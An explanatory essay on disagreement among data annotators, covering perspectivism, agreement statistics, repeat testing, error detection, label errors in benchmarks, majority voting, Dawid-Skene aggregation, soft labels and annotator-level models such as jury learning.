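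Indexing a label also requires specifying whose standard applies. Kölbel lists several ways to complete the claim that Matisse is better than Picasso, which could be about the speaker's preferences, the taste of the speaker's group, or the taste of the experts whom society recognises. Likewise, "offensive" could mean offensive to this annotator, to most of the people the comment describes, or to the platform's moderators. Whether a comment is offensive in each sense is a factual question, but annotator 17 has special authority only over whether it offends her. If she says what most people would find offensive, she is making an estimate, and a survey could prove her wrong.

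Dates matter for the same reason. MacFarlane recalls that he called fish sticks delicious when he was ten, and says he now disagrees with his younger self. It is still true that he liked fish sticks at ten, but that is a poor guide to what he would enjoy today. If Helen stops liking safety warnings, her old labels remain a correct record of what she used to think, but the shop has less reason to train a model on them.

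### Correct by decree

Dataset designers can also write a rule that tells annotators which answer to give. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Paul Röttger, Bertie Vidgen, Dirk Hovy and Janet Pierrehumbert distinguish two ways of asking for labels. In descriptive annotation, designers encourage annotators to give their own views, so that the dataset captures a range of opinion. In prescriptive annotation, designers ask all annotators to apply a single view set out in guidelines. Röttger and his co-authors advise designers to aim explicitly for one or the other.

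The shop could ask its clerks "which description do you prefer?" or "which description follows our style guide?" Suppose the guide sets a limit of 20 words. Tom then gets the second question wrong if he picks the long description, even if he would rather read it. The manager's rule makes the short description the correct answer without showing that short descriptions are better, so Tom can still disagree with the limit.

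A label is correct under a guideline if it matches what the rule-writer meant. Suppose a manager writes the rule "do not merge refurbished phones with new ones", and a clerk finds an "open-box" phone that a customer returned unused. If the manager was thinking of such phones when she wrote the rule, the clerk can ask her what she intended. If she never thought about them, there is no right answer until she decides, much as there was no right label for the blur between a "5" and a "7" that Lang and Baum showed their annotators.

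Annotators have to use judgement even when they have official answers to work from. Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, studied the answers that 299 people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about COVID-19. Four students scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and national health ministries. Their agreement on the seven main questions was moderate to substantial, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.42 to 0.70. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and gives some credit for near misses. The students had to decide how much of the official answer a respondent had given in their own words, and two careful readers can differ on that by a quarter of a point.

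Kellert and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes more from the difficulty of the questions than from individual graders, because the question accounted for 33.7% of the variance in scores and the grader for only 1.1%. But the question's share of the variance doesn't measure disagreement between graders. If most respondents got one question wrong and another right, that share would be large even if the four students grading agreed about every answer. The 1.1% does suggest that no student was much more generous than the others overall.

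The official answers were also partly policy decisions. One question asked for the safe distance between people. The WHO advised at least one metre and the American health authorities advised six feet, so whether "one metre" is correct depends on whose advice is used. How the virus spreads is a matter of fact, but a "safe" distance also depends on how much risk the authority setting it is willing to accept.

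### Weak and strong perspectivism

Descriptive annotation leaves a project with several labels for each record. Perspectivists argue that differences between these labels can be informative and that researchers shouldn't automatically treat them as noise. In 2023, Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile distinguished weak and strong versions of this view. As Sirotkina explains it, a weak perspectivist accepts that annotators differ, and may give some of them more weight, but still produces one label for each record. A strong perspectivist keeps all the answers and trains a model to predict their distribution or how each group would answer.

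Other researchers define weak and strong perspectivism differently. Khurana and colleagues call an approach weak if it considers several views during annotation, and strong if it also represents them in the model's output. Kellert and colleagues use "weak" for keeping the individual labels and "strong" for building the disagreement into training, evaluation and explanation. A shop that averaged its clerks' answers and deleted the originals could therefore be weakly perspectivist in Sirotkina's sense but not perspectivist at all in Kellert's. It is safer to say which labels a project stores and what its model predicts than to use either term.

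Sirotkina's own classifier is a good example of the strong version. She trained it on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. It predicts which political and social groups will view an image more favourably, rather than giving the image one score. These predictions are factual claims about groups, just as "annotator 17 found this offensive" is a factual claim about a person, so a new survey could show that they are wrong.

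Sirotkina doesn't recommend this for every task. For factual coding, such as recording whether a bill passed, she thinks a single label is appropriate and warns that a strong perspectivist may mistake noise for a point of view. But it is hard to tell which kind of task one has. She classes disagreement that follows partisanship, race or gender as a genuine difference in evaluation, but people can also make factual mistakes along those lines. Suppose annotators estimate the crowd size in a photograph of a political rally, and the politician's supporters give higher numbers than the politician's opponents. Their disagreement follows party lines, but the photograph shows a fixed number of people, so they can't all be right.

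### The case for a single standard

The philosopher Huw Price argues that people benefit from treating disagreement as a sign of error. As Kölbel summarises the argument, a community whose members could contradict each other without anyone being wrong would have little reason to discuss their differences, and so would lose the chance to pool their knowledge and catch their mistakes. Annotation carries the same risk. If two clerks disagree about a pair of kettles and the shop's manager assumes they just have different perspectives, nobody will go to the warehouse to check.

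Kölbel accepts that argument is valuable but thinks it most sensible to allow faultless disagreement about some subjects and rule it out for others. Discussion can be useful even where faultless disagreement is allowed. MacFarlane points out that people can change each other's tastes by drawing attention to features or making comparisons. Tom might persuade Helen to prefer the long description by telling her how many customers ask whether the kettle switches itself off. That would be a good reason for her to change her label, unlike wanting it to match Tom's.

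A platform also has practical reasons to apply a single standard. It has to remove a comment or leave it up, and it would be unfair to remove one person's comment and keep another's just because different moderators were on duty. People need to know the rules to follow them or to appeal against a decision. These are strong reasons for one policy, but they don't show that a moderator who would have drawn the line elsewhere has misread the comment.

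A platform can apply one policy without hiding such differences. It could ask each moderator whether a comment breaks the policy and, separately, whether she finds it offensive. A supervisor could correct her first answer by pointing to the relevant rule, but would leave the second as she gave it. If moderators kept finding permitted comments offensive, the people who write the policy would have a reason to review it.

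## Telling mistakes from differences of view

A supervisor can correct a moderator who has misapplied a rule only if she knows it happened. Often she sees only that two people gave different answers. The usual first step is to measure how much the answers differ.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Helen and Tom each read the same 100 product descriptions and decide whether each one is good enough to publish.

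| | Tom: yes | Tom: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen: yes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Helen: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 60 descriptions, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Helen and Tom, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

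Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If two clerks each mark five pairs of listings out of 100 as the same product, with no pair in common, they still agree on 90 pairs. Kappa is about −0.05, because clerks who each marked five pairs at random would agree on 90.5 pairs on average.

Fleiss's kappa covers more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Researchers using these coefficients have traditionally assumed that each record has one true label, as Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*. The coefficients can be calculated without that assumption, but they don't show why a score is low.

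Helen and Tom could have produced their table in different ways. Perhaps a style guide settles every case, but each of them independently follows it only 72% of the time, so they agree on about 60% of cases (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.6). Perhaps nobody told them whether "publish" meant on the website or in the printed catalogue. Or perhaps both were careful and understood the question, and Tom likes longer descriptions.

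In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) group the causes of disagreement under the data, the task and the annotator, and separate systematic causes from random ones. The task can matter more than the item being labelled. Raumanns and colleagues give the example of four photographs that people can easily sort into cats and dogs, but not into calm and playful animals. Causes also interact, as when an ambiguous remark means different things to different social groups.

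Even experts find it hard to tell why annotators disagree. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) compared the reasons found in annotators' own explanations with the reasons linguists had proposed for the same disagreements. Agreement between the two classifications was low, with an alpha of only 0.30.

Working conditions can also affect agreement scores. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within the same minute and 33 points lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The long gaps were mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so the delay may not have caused the drop. A researcher who saw only the later batches might have concluded that those tweets were unusually open to interpretation.

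### Asking the same person twice

A repeat test can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose Helen and Tom judge the descriptions again a month later, and each gives the same answer as before 90% of the time. If random slips were the only reason their answers differed, Tom would agree with Helen about as often as he agrees with himself, which is on about 90 descriptions. They agree on only 60, so random slips alone don't explain the disagreement.

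One can even estimate how far apart they are. With yes-or-no answers, 90% self-agreement corresponds to a slip about 5% of the time. Where Helen and Tom have the same settled answer, they will agree 90% of the time. Where their settled answers differ, they will agree only when one of them slips, which happens about 10% of the time. If d is the share of descriptions on which their settled answers differ, then

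0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.6

and d is 0.375. They have opposite settled answers on more than a third of the descriptions. If each had agreed with their own earlier answers only 60% of the time, slips alone could have explained the table.

Real annotators are often less consistent than Helen and Tom. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If two such annotators disagree with each other 25% of the time, their inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement, without any difference of view.

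*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports that when annotators rescored ambiguous images after five months, their scores had a correlation of 0.788 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. This suggests that annotators differed in some stable ways, but that much of the variation came from the same person scoring an image differently at different times.

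The test works badly if people remember their first answers, or if the repeated records are unusually easy. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which one person marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The same legal formulas kept recurring, which showed whether the annotator marked them up the same way weeks or months later. The paper treats the result as an upper limit on consistency in the rest of the collection, since formulas are the easiest text to annotate consistently. It also warns that a second annotator might have made different choices just as consistently.

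Errors can persist, so a stable difference doesn't prove subjectivity either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures.

Their statistical framework divides the error in a label into the difficulty of the record, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. For subjective questions, the true answer depends on the annotator i as well as the record j, as in g(x, a), but the framework splits it into two parts:

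μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the shared interpretation of the record, and δ_ij is annotator i's own stable departure from it. But if an annotator gives the same unusual answer every time, we can't tell from the labels alone whether it is a personal truth or a persistent mistake, so it helps to know why she gave it.

### Asking for reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate variation by collecting annotators' reasons for their labels. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second statement follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

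Four annotators labelled 500 such items, all chosen from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item several labels but had to write a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepted their own reason.

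In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One of the four annotators chose entailment, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but later rejected that reason, as did the other three. Two chose neutral because the premise doesn't give a maximum price, and all four accepted that reason. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents, not dollars. Two of the other three annotators accepted this reason, but the label counts as an error because the annotator who gave the reason later rejected it.

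Annotators stood by 88.6% of their reasons. Of the 878 different labels given to the items, 129 turned out to be errors, and the rest still averaged 1.5 per item. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once labels rejected by their own annotators were removed, and to 0.69 when only labels with majority support from the other annotators remained. The rise to 0.69 doesn't show that the removed labels were mistakes, because removing labels that other people reject will raise agreement whether those labels are mistakes or minority readings.

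Letting annotators decide whether their own labels were mistakes protects minority readings, but also false beliefs they hold consistently. An annotator may also reject a reason she gave earlier because it was badly worded, or because someone else's reason has persuaded her, without having made a mistake the first time.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various methods could find the errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The researchers scored each ranking by its average precision, which is high when the real errors come near the top.

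| Method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Best method based only on how a small model learned the labels | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the labels and reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers from an earlier project | 32.5% | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| The other annotators' judgements of the reasons | 46.5% | 47 |

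The small model flagged labels to which it kept assigning low probability during training. These flags were a poor guide on their own, but using them to break ties in the four annotators' votes gave the best average precision, 50.4%. GPT-4 came close to the human judges on the top 100, but it is a 2023 model, so its score doesn't indicate how well current models would do.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that the four annotators' votes predicted errors better than those of 100 crowdworkers, and they take this as a sign that a few trained people are enough. But part of that advantage comes from how an error is defined. A label with four supporters counts as an error only if all four withdraw their reasons, while a label with one supporter needs only one withdrawal, so votes from the same four people were bound to predict errors fairly well.

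Chew and colleagues reanalysed the dataset in 2026 using two definitions of an error. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between records than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. Ambiguous records had about nine times the odds of an error, but some of this link is circular because they identified ambiguity partly from the annotations.

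The pattern reversed when an error was defined as a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected. Annotators differed a great deal (1.19) and records hardly at all (0.05), and ambiguous records had slightly lower odds of an error. Four annotators are too few to estimate the spread between people precisely. Still, a manager using the first definition would probably rewrite the difficult questions, while one using the second would probably talk to the annotators.

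Most people who label natural language inference examples don't seem torn between answers. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of their responses. The labels varied largely because different people were clear about different answers.

### Opinions that may not exist

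People can give a clear answer to a question without having held that opinion before they were asked. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to another. He concluded that these people had no real opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that a second model, trained on people's judgements, scores highly. They place annotators' responses on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes contain no information about what the person values, while genuine preferences stay much the same over time and under different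 wordings. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, fall in between. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers failures such as an annotator not reading the answer.

To classify a response, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating the question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options and comparing the person's answers to related questions. These checks will not reveal that one annotator consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" while another consistently reads it as "comforting". Finding that difference requires interviewing the annotators or analysing how different groups use the scale.

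They tried the first check on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

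The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, including the answer about West, which could seem either balanced or evasive. They classed four as artifacts and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also based the classification largely on whether they could imagine having a preference about the content. PRISM's participants often compared several models' answers, so the greeting may have scored 100 alongside poor answers and 10 alongside friendlier ones.

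To study the effect of rewording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. However, one of these requests referred to maximising power output, so some people might have read it as an engineer's question.

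### Does filtering remove noise or people?

The paper's best-known result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. Removing those annotators would make sense if they were answering at random, but the measure of inconsistency doesn't test whether they give the same answer when shown the same prompt again.

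Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 because she thinks some are innocent and others dangerous, while her colleague rates all five at 90. The first annotator may well look less consistent on this measure, even if she would give the same five ratings next month. If the prompts do differ in how harmful they are, she may also be the better judge.

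The people with high ratios also tended to find prompts less harmful. Their average rating was 13.19 points lower than that of the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a bias that comes with unstable answers. It could also mean that people who are more permissive make finer distinctions within a theme, in which case the filter would remove a point of view. (The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall average by roughly half as much.)

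The 18.6% figure should also be read with care. The simulation behind it drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on each prompt. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the other half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%, while the two counts together make 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. It would also help to know how many verdicts change with a random half of the annotators, because a panel of five is unreliable whenever opinion is almost evenly divided.

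Demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude one sex or age group. But it can still remove a view from the dataset even if every demographic group remains. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering leads to better models.

Removing questions on which annotators disagree can also distort results. In the study of COVID-19 answers from Ecuador and Peru, Kellert and colleagues found that city dwellers scored higher than rural people overall, and by a wider margin on questions where the graders agreed closely. Rural people scored higher on questions with moderate agreement. The two sets contained different questions, so the graders' disagreement may not have caused the reversal, but a researcher who kept only the high-agreement questions would have exaggerated the overall gap.

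An actual repeat test would be a fairer basis for a filter, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe a cheap one. Each annotator sees 15 to 20 records a second time, with at least 20 other records in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The test would expose someone answering at random, but little else. If an annotator repeats 18 of 20 answers, her true consistency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so it would be unwise to rank careful annotators by their scores.

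It also seems better to discard unstable answers than to exclude the people who gave them, because someone who rates greetings almost at random may still have firm views about insurrection.

### When the answer key is wrong

Labels can also be wrong when a question has a right answer. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowdworkers chose between the original label, the algorithm's suggestion, both, or neither. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

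Much harder tests have had more errors. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When two mathematicians disagree about one of these answers, they can go through the derivation until one of them finds the mistake, even if it is in the answer key.

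In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether a model's solution is correct. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had chosen the ones where a fault was most likely. Software developers had screened and approved the whole benchmark in 2024 without catching these faults.

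An auditor can often show that a test is faulty by running a program it rejected and seeing that the program does what the problem asked. The case is harder when the test requires a feature that the problem description never mentions, because the auditor has to decide whether the description or the test sets the standard. A programmer who saw only the description could not have known about the extra feature, so it is reasonable to go by the description and correct the test.

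## Combining the answers of several people

Even careful checking rarely produces a single answer for every record. For example, five clerks may each look carefully at a pair of listings, and three may answer "same" and two "different". A classifier usually trains on a single label, so most projects take the majority vote. How well this works depends on whether the question has a right answer.

### Why five clerks beat one

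Suppose it does, and that each clerk is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If five clerks are each wrong about one pair in five, their majority vote is wrong about one pair in seventeen. With eleven such clerks, the vote would be right 98.8% of the time. Asking one clerk five times doesn't help if she repeats her mistakes, but five clerks may make different ones.

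The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters' errors are independent and that every voter has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows (keeping to odd numbers to avoid ties), with a probability that approaches 1. Below one half, the effect reverses, so five clerks who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

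Independence is hard to achieve, because even clerks who never speak to each other see the same evidence and have had the same training, so they can make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls these influences common causes. In the shop, one pair in ten might have a misleading photograph, so that each clerk judges 35% of those pairs correctly and 85% of the rest. Each clerk still judges 80% of pairs correctly overall. But a panel of five now gets about 90% of pairs right instead of 94.2%, and a panel of 101 does no better, because it gets nearly all the clear pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

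Considering the misleading pairs separately would make the clerks' answers independent again, but the clerks are right less than half the time on those pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, and rejects the conclusion that a huge group is infallible. The theorem also applies only to decisions that are "correctness-apt", meaning that something other than the vote makes them correct or incorrect.

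### Weighting clerks without an answer key

A majority vote gives the best and worst clerks the same influence. The shop could give the better clerks more weight if it knew how accurate they were, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct answers, which the shop is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way around this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on patient records, where nobody may know a patient's "true" response to a question.

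Their method describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true label. This contains more information than a single accuracy figure. For example, a clerk who often calls identical products "different" but never calls different products "same" is very reliable when she says "same" but unreliable when she says "different".

Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, set out the procedure in roughly these steps:

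1. Take the majority answer as a provisional label for every record.
2. Count how often each annotator gave each answer to records with each provisional label. This fills in her confusion matrix. Count how common each label is, too.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each label for every record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a record's true label is c is proportional to

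p(c) × π₁(l₁ | c) × π₂(l₂ | c) × …

where p(c) is the share of records with label c, and π₁(l₁ | c) is the probability that the first annotator would give the answer she gave if c were true. To see how this can overrule a majority, take a batch in which 40% of pairs match. Ruth says "same" about 95% of matching pairs and 5% of the others. Two new clerks say "same" about 60% of matching pairs and 40% of the others. Ruth calls a pair "different" and both new clerks call it "same". The product for "same" is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0072, and for "different" it is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0912. The probability that the products are the same is therefore 0.0072 / 0.0984, or about 7%, despite the vote of two to one.

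Dawid and Skene described the procedure as slow but sure. Sinha and colleagues achieved similar accuracy up to 7.84 times faster by turning the probabilities into definite labels after every round.

The method assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and that an annotator's answer depends on the record only through that label. Under the second assumption, a clerk is as likely to misjudge two obviously different kettles as two nearly identical ones. Later versions relax this by also estimating each record's difficulty. Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. If six of eight clerks wrongly believe that the steel and the brushed-steel kettle are one product, their answer becomes the provisional label, and the two clerks who are right start with lower estimated accuracy.

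### The same vote on a matter of taste

If the shop asks which of two descriptions is nicer to read, and 60% of its customers prefer description A, the formula for five clerks still applies, with 0.6 in place of 0.8. Most customers on a panel of five will prefer A 68% of the time, and most on a panel of 101 will prefer it about 98% of the time.

In the factual case, a larger panel meant fewer wrong labels. Here it makes the shop more certain which description most customers prefer, a fact about the customers that could be worth knowing. But 40% of them still prefer B, however many people the shop asks. A large panel would have produced the same label if 99% had preferred A, so a model trained on that label can't learn whether the preference was nearly unanimous or divided.

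Dawid and Skene's method makes this worse. In a hypothetical case, ten clerks judge 100 pairs of descriptions, choosing the left or the right one in each. In 50 pairs, one description is full of spelling mistakes and everybody prefers the other. In the other 50, both are well written, but one is short and one is long, and the short one is on the left in half of these pairs. Six clerks always prefer the short one and four, including Tom, always prefer the long one. Nobody chooses the wrong description by accident.

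The provisional labels follow the majority, so all 50 divided pairs are labeled "short". When the method fills in the confusion matrices, the six clerks in the majority agree with the labels on all 100 pairs. Tom and his three allies agree on 50, the number expected from random guessing, so the method gives their answers no weight in the next round. Its final estimate is that the short descriptions are certainly better, even though the clerks split six to four over them.

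If opinion had been divided on all 100 pairs, Tom's matrix would show him as wrong every time, and the method would count his vote for a long description as evidence for the short one. That is sensible for a clerk who has confused two buttons on the screen, but Tom has accurately reported what he likes.

This comes from the models' assumptions, not from a flaw in the mathematics. Xu and Jurgens point out that such models place a single hidden label behind each record, so they can explain disagreement only by annotators' unreliability or a task's difficulty. A repeat test would show that Tom is consistent, but the method cannot use that in his favour.

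### Keeping the split

The simplest alternative is to keep the share of votes for each answer. If three of five people prefer A, the record's label becomes 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This is a soft label, and *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) calls this version of it "naive soft" labelling. A model can learn from it by minimising

−0.6 log P(A) − 0.4 log P(B)

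The loss is smallest, at 0.67 using natural logarithms, when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. It rises to 1.85 if the model gives A a probability of 0.99. With a majority label, the loss would instead keep falling as the probability of A approached 1. According to Sirotkina, switching to soft labels means changing one line in existing software, and majority voting became standard mainly because annotation platforms were built to produce single labels.

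Extra annotators are still useful for soft labels, though for a different reason than in the jury theorem. They make the estimated share more precise. With five answers, the standard error of a 60% share is about 22 percentage points, so the panel could easily have split four to one or two to three instead. With 101 answers, it is about 5 points. The shop may not need that many people for every pair, because a model can combine answers from similar pairs.

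Dawid and Skene's method can also give a factual question a label of 0.6, but in that case the number measures uncertainty about the answer, which someone could remove by checking the fact directly.

Soft labels also don't show whether people disagree because their preferences differ or because they answered carelessly. If 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, they produce the same label as 100 people who barely looked but chose A at the same rate. And a platform that removes every comment the model predicts more than half of people would call toxic is still applying majority rule. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a designer who has to make such decisions needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do.

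### Predicting what each annotator would say

A model has to track who gave each label in order to estimate g(x, a), a separate answer for each annotator a on record x, instead of one answer per record.

Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs for predicting each annotator's answers. In one, all annotators share the part of the network that processes the text, and each has a small final layer that turns its output into a prediction. In the other, the model learns a short list of numbers for each annotator, called an embedding, and combines it with the text. People who tend to answer alike usually have similar embeddings. Embeddings suit large projects better, because a final layer for each of several thousand people is hard to train when most of them have labelled only a few records.

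Either way, the model needs a rule for how much to use other people's answers when predicting one person's. If Tom has judged only four descriptions, a model that treats him entirely separately has almost nothing to learn from, while one that treats him like everyone else ignores his taste. Partial pooling is a compromise that starts from what is typical of annotators, or of those who resemble Tom, and moves towards his own answers as they accumulate. Xu and Jurgens find it the most successful of the approaches they survey.

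A project can also infer a separate label for each demographic group. NUTMEG, a 2025 method in Xu and Jurgens's survey, does this while keeping Dawid and Skene's idea of estimating each person's competence. Careless members count for less in their group's label, and a view that most of the group shares is kept even if other groups outvote it. However, people who disagree with their own group may still look incompetent. Xu and Jurgens also warn that predictions for a group with little data may amount to stereotypes.

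### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues model individuals and let the designer decide whose answers count. Their system works like this:

1. It learns to predict each annotator's rating from the text, the annotator's past labels and characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. The designer fills the seats of a jury, for instance six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four racial groups.
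3. The system draws annotators who fit those seats and predicts how each would rate a new comment.
4. It repeats the draw many times, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

The jury's composition can change the verdict even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose 70% of women and 40% of men would call a comment toxic. If a quarter of a dataset's annotators are women, 47.5% of all annotators would call it toxic, and a majority vote would leave it up. On a jury that is half women, the figure is 55%, and the comment would come down. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows the designer how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

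Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white people in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. It was even better at predicting the combined ratings, with an error of 0.27 compared with the standard model's 0.41.

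The lower errors are good evidence that annotators differ in ways a model can learn. The 14% is harder to interpret, because a changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one and there is no answer key to check it against. The jurors also never see the new comments. They may have labelled a few dozen comments for a different purpose, and a program now predicts their votes. A platform could check these predictions by showing some of the decisive comments to real people from the same groups.

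### What recent tests found

Modelling every annotator can take a lot of computation. GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, has 82 annotators, one of whom labelled only three comments while another labelled 4,800. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation by sorting annotators into a few clusters based on how often they agree. Each cluster gets its own label for every record. The model learns to predict the clusters' labels, and a vote among its predictions gives the final answer.

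The tests used 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. On hate speech, a model trained on majority labels had an average macro F1 of 61.2 (F1 calculated for each class and then averaged), while the best version that kept the labels separate reached 73.9. The gains were about 12 points on sentiment and about 4 on emotion.

Three of the 13 languages account for three-quarters of the total hate-speech gain. The score for isiZulu rose from 21.0 to 89.7. The median gain was smaller but still considerable, at 6.4 points.

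Some of the majority models also seem to have learned almost nothing. About 66% of the Mozambican Portuguese tweets in the sentiment data are neutral. A program that answered "neutral" every time would score a macro F1 of 26.5, the same as the majority model. The English hate-speech model scored within about a tenth of a point of a program that never labels anything as hate. Better training might have closed some of the gap without any change to the labels.

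Fully separate models for each annotator did worse than the majority model on eight of the 15 datasets where Belay and colleagues compared them. One reason is that some annotators label far fewer examples than others. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one person had labelled 7,982 tweets and another only 676, so the second person's model had little training data.

These tests don't show whether clustering protects minority views, because Belay and colleagues scored every method against the majority's labels. A higher score means that keeping the views separate during training helped predict what most people said. That is useful, but a method could score well and still misrepresent everyone else. Including other annotators' views in the scoring can change the result a great deal. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on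 a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, once the scoring took account of annotators outside the majority.

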